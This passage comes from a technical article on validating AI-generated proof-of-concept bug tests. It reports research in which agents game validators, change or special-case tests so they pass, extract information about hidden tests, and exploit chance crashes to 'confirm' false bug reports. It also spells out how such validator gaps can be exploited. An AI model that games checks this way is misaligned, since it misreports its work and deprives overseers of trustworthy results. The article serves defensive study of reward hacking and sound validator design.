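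The results of PoVSmith's tests are also hard to interpret because the tests don't share a convention for success. Most signal the vulnerability by failing, but some do so by passing. Among the failing tests, some produce the same error as an example test from the library's developers, and others produce a completely different one. A pipeline could make judging easier by requiring every PoC to report success in the same way. Kanchi and colleagues also plan to run each test against a patched library, which would expose many of the bad tests. The Fastjson test would still pass that control because it reads the version number.

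A judge that only reads the code may also confirm the wrong bug. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave models source files containing bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model had reportedly found, and asked them to find the same bugs. A second model call checked each finding against the source. Because this check could confirm a plausible bug other than the target, or reject a nearly correct description of the target, David and Gervais scored the results by hand.

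### When both models make the same mistake

If a model overlooks the length check in `read_packet` while writing a PoC, a second copy of that model may overlook it while reviewing. Suppose the model misses the check in 20% of its attempts. If the two copies' mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if something about the code reliably confuses the model, the review may add almost nothing.

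Re-running the PoC limits this problem because a misunderstanding shared by both models can't produce a sanitizer report. It helps less when the report is real but its meaning is in dispute, as with the direct call to `copy_name`.

Nobody seems to have measured how much shared blind spots matter for PoC review. Both ANYPoC variants and every MJOLNIR run used one model throughout. Kanchi and colleagues tried other agents as test writers on 33 tasks, keeping GPT-5.1 as the judge. It correctly judged 24 of the 33 tests from OpenAI's Codex, 26 from Google's Gemini Code Assist and 24 from Mistral's agent. They suggest that models from the same family may share weaknesses, but a difference of two tests is no real evidence for that, especially since the judge did no better on Mistral's tests than on Codex's.

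*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses several models to check how many of the bugs that agents report in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects are real. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash each receive the report and the code, and each must write its own proof of concept using realistic input. If they disagree, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra take over, and if those two also disagree, the result is "inconclusive".

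This design also removes the first agent's PoC and log, so a judge can't be swayed by them. A person graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. Of the 131 findings that neither the person nor the panel called inconclusive, they agreed on 93%. That is encouraging, but the figure excludes 49 findings that were probably among the hardest. Most of the findings were also valid, so graders guessing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 70% of the time.

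All four models in a panel like this may still misread the same code in the same way. The panel also takes more compute, because several models have to build a PoC from scratch. It may make sense to reserve the panel for reports that a pipeline is about to send to a maintainer.

A log can influence even a checker that runs the PoC itself. ANYPoC's checker reads the generator's logs before it decides which signal to expect. The faulty harness, for example, passes a 10-byte array to `read_packet` but gives its length as 64 bytes. The generator's log shows a sanitizer report at `packet.c:3`, the line that the bug report names. A careless checker would record that as the expected signal, re-run the harness, get the same report and accept the PoC.

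If the checker had written down its expectation from the bug report alone, it should have expected a *write* past the end of `buf`, but the sanitizer reports a *read* past the end of an array that belongs to the harness. An ordinary program could detect this mismatch by comparing the access type and variable name. Bo Chen took this precaution in the audit of 102 published cases by writing down what each vulnerability should do before running anything.

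The same reasoning applies to the first agent's explanation, which MJOLNIR's final reviewer receives along with the PoC. An explanation can save time, especially if a test is long, but it also presents the evidence in the way most favourable to the claim. A pipeline could have the reviewer give a verdict based on the code and output first, and reveal the explanation only if the reviewer can't work out what the test does.

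## What happens when agents are optimised against the validator

Every kind of validator described so far has gaps that let some PoCs pass without showing the bug. An agent that uses such a gap is gaming the specification. An agent that hasn't been optimised against the validator may rarely do this, because nothing steers it towards the gaps. That changes once somebody uses the validator's verdicts to decide what to keep.

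A pipeline may let an agent retry and keep the first PoC that passes. A developer may keep whichever written instructions led to the most accepted PoCs. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward, and that reward could be the validator's acceptance. The agent doesn't have to intend to cheat in any of these cases.

The faulty harness takes the first byte of a file as `len` and the rest as the packet. If ten bytes follow, any first byte from 11 to 64 makes `memcpy` read past the end of the packet, and the sanitizer reports it. A random first byte does this about one time in five. So if the validator accepts any sanitizer report, an agent that believes the claim about `copy_name` could get a "confirmation" by chance within a few tries. A developer who collects tips from successful runs would see "put a larger length in the first byte" as good advice.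 A false report can succeed only through gaps like this, so selecting for success on false reports can only favour exploiting them.

### What retries do to a small error rate

Retries raise the chance that a validator accepts a false report. If it wrongly accepts 1% of the PoCs that agents submit for false reports, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred.

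Retries also confirm real bugs, so a fair comparison counts both true and false confirmations. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports are true, and each attempt on a true report has a 30% chance of producing a valid PoC. The agent stops retrying a report once the validator accepts a PoC for it.

| Attempts allowed per report | True bugs confirmed | False reports confirmed | Share of confirmations that are true |
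|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 56% |
| 5 | 33 | 47 | 41% |
| 10 | 39 | 92 | 30% |
| 50 | 40 | 379 | 10% |
| 100 | 40 | 609 | 6% |

The first few retries may well be worthwhile, since they nearly triple the number of true bugs found, but going from ten attempts to a hundred adds about one true bug and more than 500 false confirmations.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the number of false confirmations could be lower or higher than 609. Suppose the 1% comes entirely from 2% of the false reports, for which the validator has a gap that the agent finds on half its attempts. Then even a hundred attempts would confirm only about 19 false reports. But an agent that learns from each rejection will be more likely to get a false report confirmed on its tenth attempt than on its first. A one-attempt error rate can't distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires running the pipeline on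 known false reports with as many retries as it allows in normal use.

### What to tell the agent after a rejection

Suppose a fake PoC has to pass three checks, and a blind guess has a one-in-ten chance of passing each. If the validator returns only "accepted" or "rejected", the agent needs about 1,000 guesses. If the validator also reports which checks failed, the agent can fix them one at a time, in about 30 guesses.

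But honest agents need feedback too. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how feedback affects both cheating and honest success on coding tasks. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions and told the agents to follow the instructions. An agent could then pass only by cheating, much as an agent with a false bug report can get it confirmed only through a gap in the validator. Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. On the unaltered tasks, it raised the honest success rate from 80% to 83%.

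For bug confirmation, it seems possible to keep most of the benefit by separating two kinds of feedback. Feedback about what the target did (its exit code, output and sanitizer report) helps an agent debug a real PoC, while feedback about which of the validator's rules the PoC broke mainly helps the agent get around them. Zhang and colleagues' verification server restricts feedback tightly, with a two-field reply.

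### A final check that the agent never sees

The validator can also withhold part of its check until the agent has finished. It might replay the PoC with a new canary, or compare the PoC with a harmless input chosen afterwards. The agent can't fit its PoC to a check it has no information about, and a PoC for a real bug should pass without being fitted to the check.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, partly because an agent can hardly produce an absurd expected value it has never seen. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents had lost their tendency to cheat. Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and prevented edits to the tests, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned its expected value.

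An agent may also try to find out what a hidden check contains. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol use intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. A validator that runs submitted code should therefore keep the final check out of that code's environment until the last submission is in.

Logging every attempt takes little effort and helps readers judge an accepted PoC. With the assumed numbers above, a PoC accepted on the first attempt has a 56% chance of being for a true bug. The chance falls to 5% for one accepted on the tenth attempt, because the agent would have confirmed nearly all the true bugs by then. Real bugs vary in difficulty, so the actual drop would be less steep, but a report that took forty submissions still deserves a closer look than one that took two. Readers can't see this difference if the pipeline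 saves only the accepted PoC.

### Paying for an honest refusal

In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues told the agents to submit a special phrase if they found an error in the task. Submitting the phrase ended the run. On one set of altered tasks from real software projects, the instruction cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

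If the pipeline also trains or selects agents, it has to reward refusals. Suppose an accepted PoC earns one point and a failed attempt earns zero. An agent that tries ten times to fake a PoC for a false report, with a 1% chance of success each time, earns about 0.1 points on average, while an honest refusal earns zero. Awarding 0.2 points for a refusal makes refusing the better choice. But if every refusal earned 0.2 points, an agent with only a 15% chance of success on a true report would also do best to give up.

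An agent should earn points for refusing to confirm a bug only when the refusal is right, which the pipeline can check on reports with known answers. Developers can create false reports by fixing a known bug and keeping its old description, as Chen and colleagues did with smart contracts. The agent should also have to name the guard that blocks the attack, such as line 8 of `packet.c`, so that it can't collect points by refusing at random.

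### When acceptance becomes the training reward

*Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) describes how models are trained against a validator in reinforcement learning. Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon and a senior executive at Bugcrowd, which supplies AI companies with training tasks. Each task puts a vulnerable program in a container. The model submits an input, and a fixed program runs it and sets the reward. Brumley rejects language models as judges because, in his experience, they "will always say they were successful hacking".

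A fixed oracle also has a problem if it rewards any crash, because most real programs contain several bugs and a model can earn the full reward every time by triggering the easiest one. Brumley worries that the model then stops learning. In a confirmation pipeline, the damage would be more direct, because one easy crash could "confirm" every report about the same program, true or false. Besides checking that each crash matches its report, a validator could flag any crash already used as proof of a different bug.

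Designers can't solve this by building programs with exactly one bug. Brumley says DARPA spent $60 million on an earlier hacking contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, and that half of its hand-made programs still had unplanned vulnerabilities. Telling the model which function is faulty avoids the easy crash but also removes most of the search the task was meant to teach.

Brumley's solution is to ask the model for all the bugs in a program and score the answer by precision (the share of submissions that are valid) and recall (the share of known bugs that the model found). If a program has four known bugs and the model submits three PoCs, two that trigger different bugs and one that does nothing, its precision is 67% and its recall is 50%. Resubmitting the same easy crash doesn't improve recall, and submitting junk lowers precision. Any new bug that the model proves is added to the list of known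 bugs.

The model isn't told how many bugs a program has, so an empty answer is allowed. But the designers first check that each program has at least one bug, so an empty answer is never the best one. A model trained only on such tasks would have little reason to learn when to report nothing. A confirmation pipeline would therefore need to add programs or reports with nothing to find. Brumley's account comes from his experience as a practitioner, and he gives no measurements of how often models return to the easiest bug.

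### Instructions that learn what counts as proof

Selection can make agents more careful if the validator is hard to fool. In *SELFOP*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) improved the written instructions of a PoC-writing agent without changing its model, GPT-5.4-mini. The agent worked through known vulnerabilities from CyberGym in batches of 16. CyberGym's patched-build test passed or failed each PoC, and then the same model analysed the runs and edited the instructions.

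In one run, the agent submitted essentially a copy of a curl regression test, which had the right format but didn't trigger the bug. The advice drawn from the analysis was to use such tests only to learn the format, then change the parts that affect the vulnerable code.

Several of the later additions concerned evidence. After the fourth batch, the instructions required the agent to run each PoC on the exact target, get a signal tied to the intended bug and reproduce it once more. After the fifth, they sorted evidence into three levels:

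| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic | A crash in a helper program or a substitute harness |
| Provisional | The PoC looks plausible, but the exact target hasn't reproduced the bug |
| Proven | The exact target fails in the same way twice, and the failure fits the reported type of bug |

The agent may submit only proven PoCs. For the 64-byte buffer, the stand-alone imitation and the direct call to `copy_name` would both stay at "diagnostic".

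The learned instructions raised the agent's success rate on 80 new tasks from 38% to 55%. The same method raised the larger GPT-5.4's rate from 49% to 67.5%. This is good evidence that optimising against a strong validator can produce useful habits. But every CyberGym task contains a real bug, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would reject a false report. The researchers also didn't test the three levels separately from the other instructions.

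In the study, the version of the instructions that scored highest on the 40 tasks used to compare versions got 62.5% on those tasks but only 51% on the 80 test tasks. Some of that drop is expected when picking the best of 14 noisy scores. Two earlier methods, which Ullah and colleagues ran unchanged, did worse because they fitted their instructions to the one reference PoC supplied for each bug.

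In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in agents that search for bugs. Their system started with no instructions and developed its own from 813 published advisories. The researchers then froze the instructions and tested them on 371 advisories published later. With GPT-5.4, the share of findings that a judge accepted as serious vulnerabilities rose from 10.7% to 27.1%. The judge was also GPT-5.4, so some of the increase could come from learning to write findings that this model accepts. But the number of target vulnerabilities for which the agent had a working exploit also rose, from 4 to 23, and this kind of learning is less likely to explain that gain because the judge ran the exploits in a separate workspace.

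### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Clearly telling newer models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate on small programming tasks from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. On larger tasks, a stricter prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Measurements from 2026 are mixed. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of gaming on tasks that no honest agent could complete:

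| Task and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to game the task | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, told not to game the task | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better in every row. But the warning seems to have made Opus 4.6 slightly worse on the interface tasks, and one run in five is still a lot for a model explicitly told not to cheat.

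By contrast, METR reported in June 2026 that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent set-up. METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, as they normally do at METR, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is so wide because too few long tasks remain. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

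The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, while the highest would put it far ahead of everything else. These were general software tasks, so the cheating rate doesn't apply to bug reports, but the scoring problem does. If a new model doubles the number of accepted PoCs, someone has to inspect a sample by hand before concluding that it finds twice as many bugs.

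METR warns that if future models show far fewer visible faults, they may have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating would therefore not prove that agents cheat less.

How a developer trains a model probably matters more than how new it is. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a large Claude model on many tasks with exploitable scoring. The model learned to exploit the scoring, and the effects spread to its other behaviour. But in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't easily carry the habit from one problem to another, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models do.

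Someone who runs a pipeline usually can't control that training, but can attack the validator before relying on it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) applies this approach to the programs that assign rewards. It repairs them, then tests the repairs against stronger agents reserved for this test. Using stronger agents is important because a validator that withstands today's model may have flaws that only the next one can exploit.

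Traps can show whether agents are looking for gaps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites several reports of frontier models hacking their own test environments. It plants a weakness in each of 89 tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses it. A bug-confirmation pipeline could set a similar trap by leaving a writable file called `verdict.json` in the agent's workspace. The real validator would ignore the file, but if an agent changed it to "accepted", its other PoCs would need a closer look.
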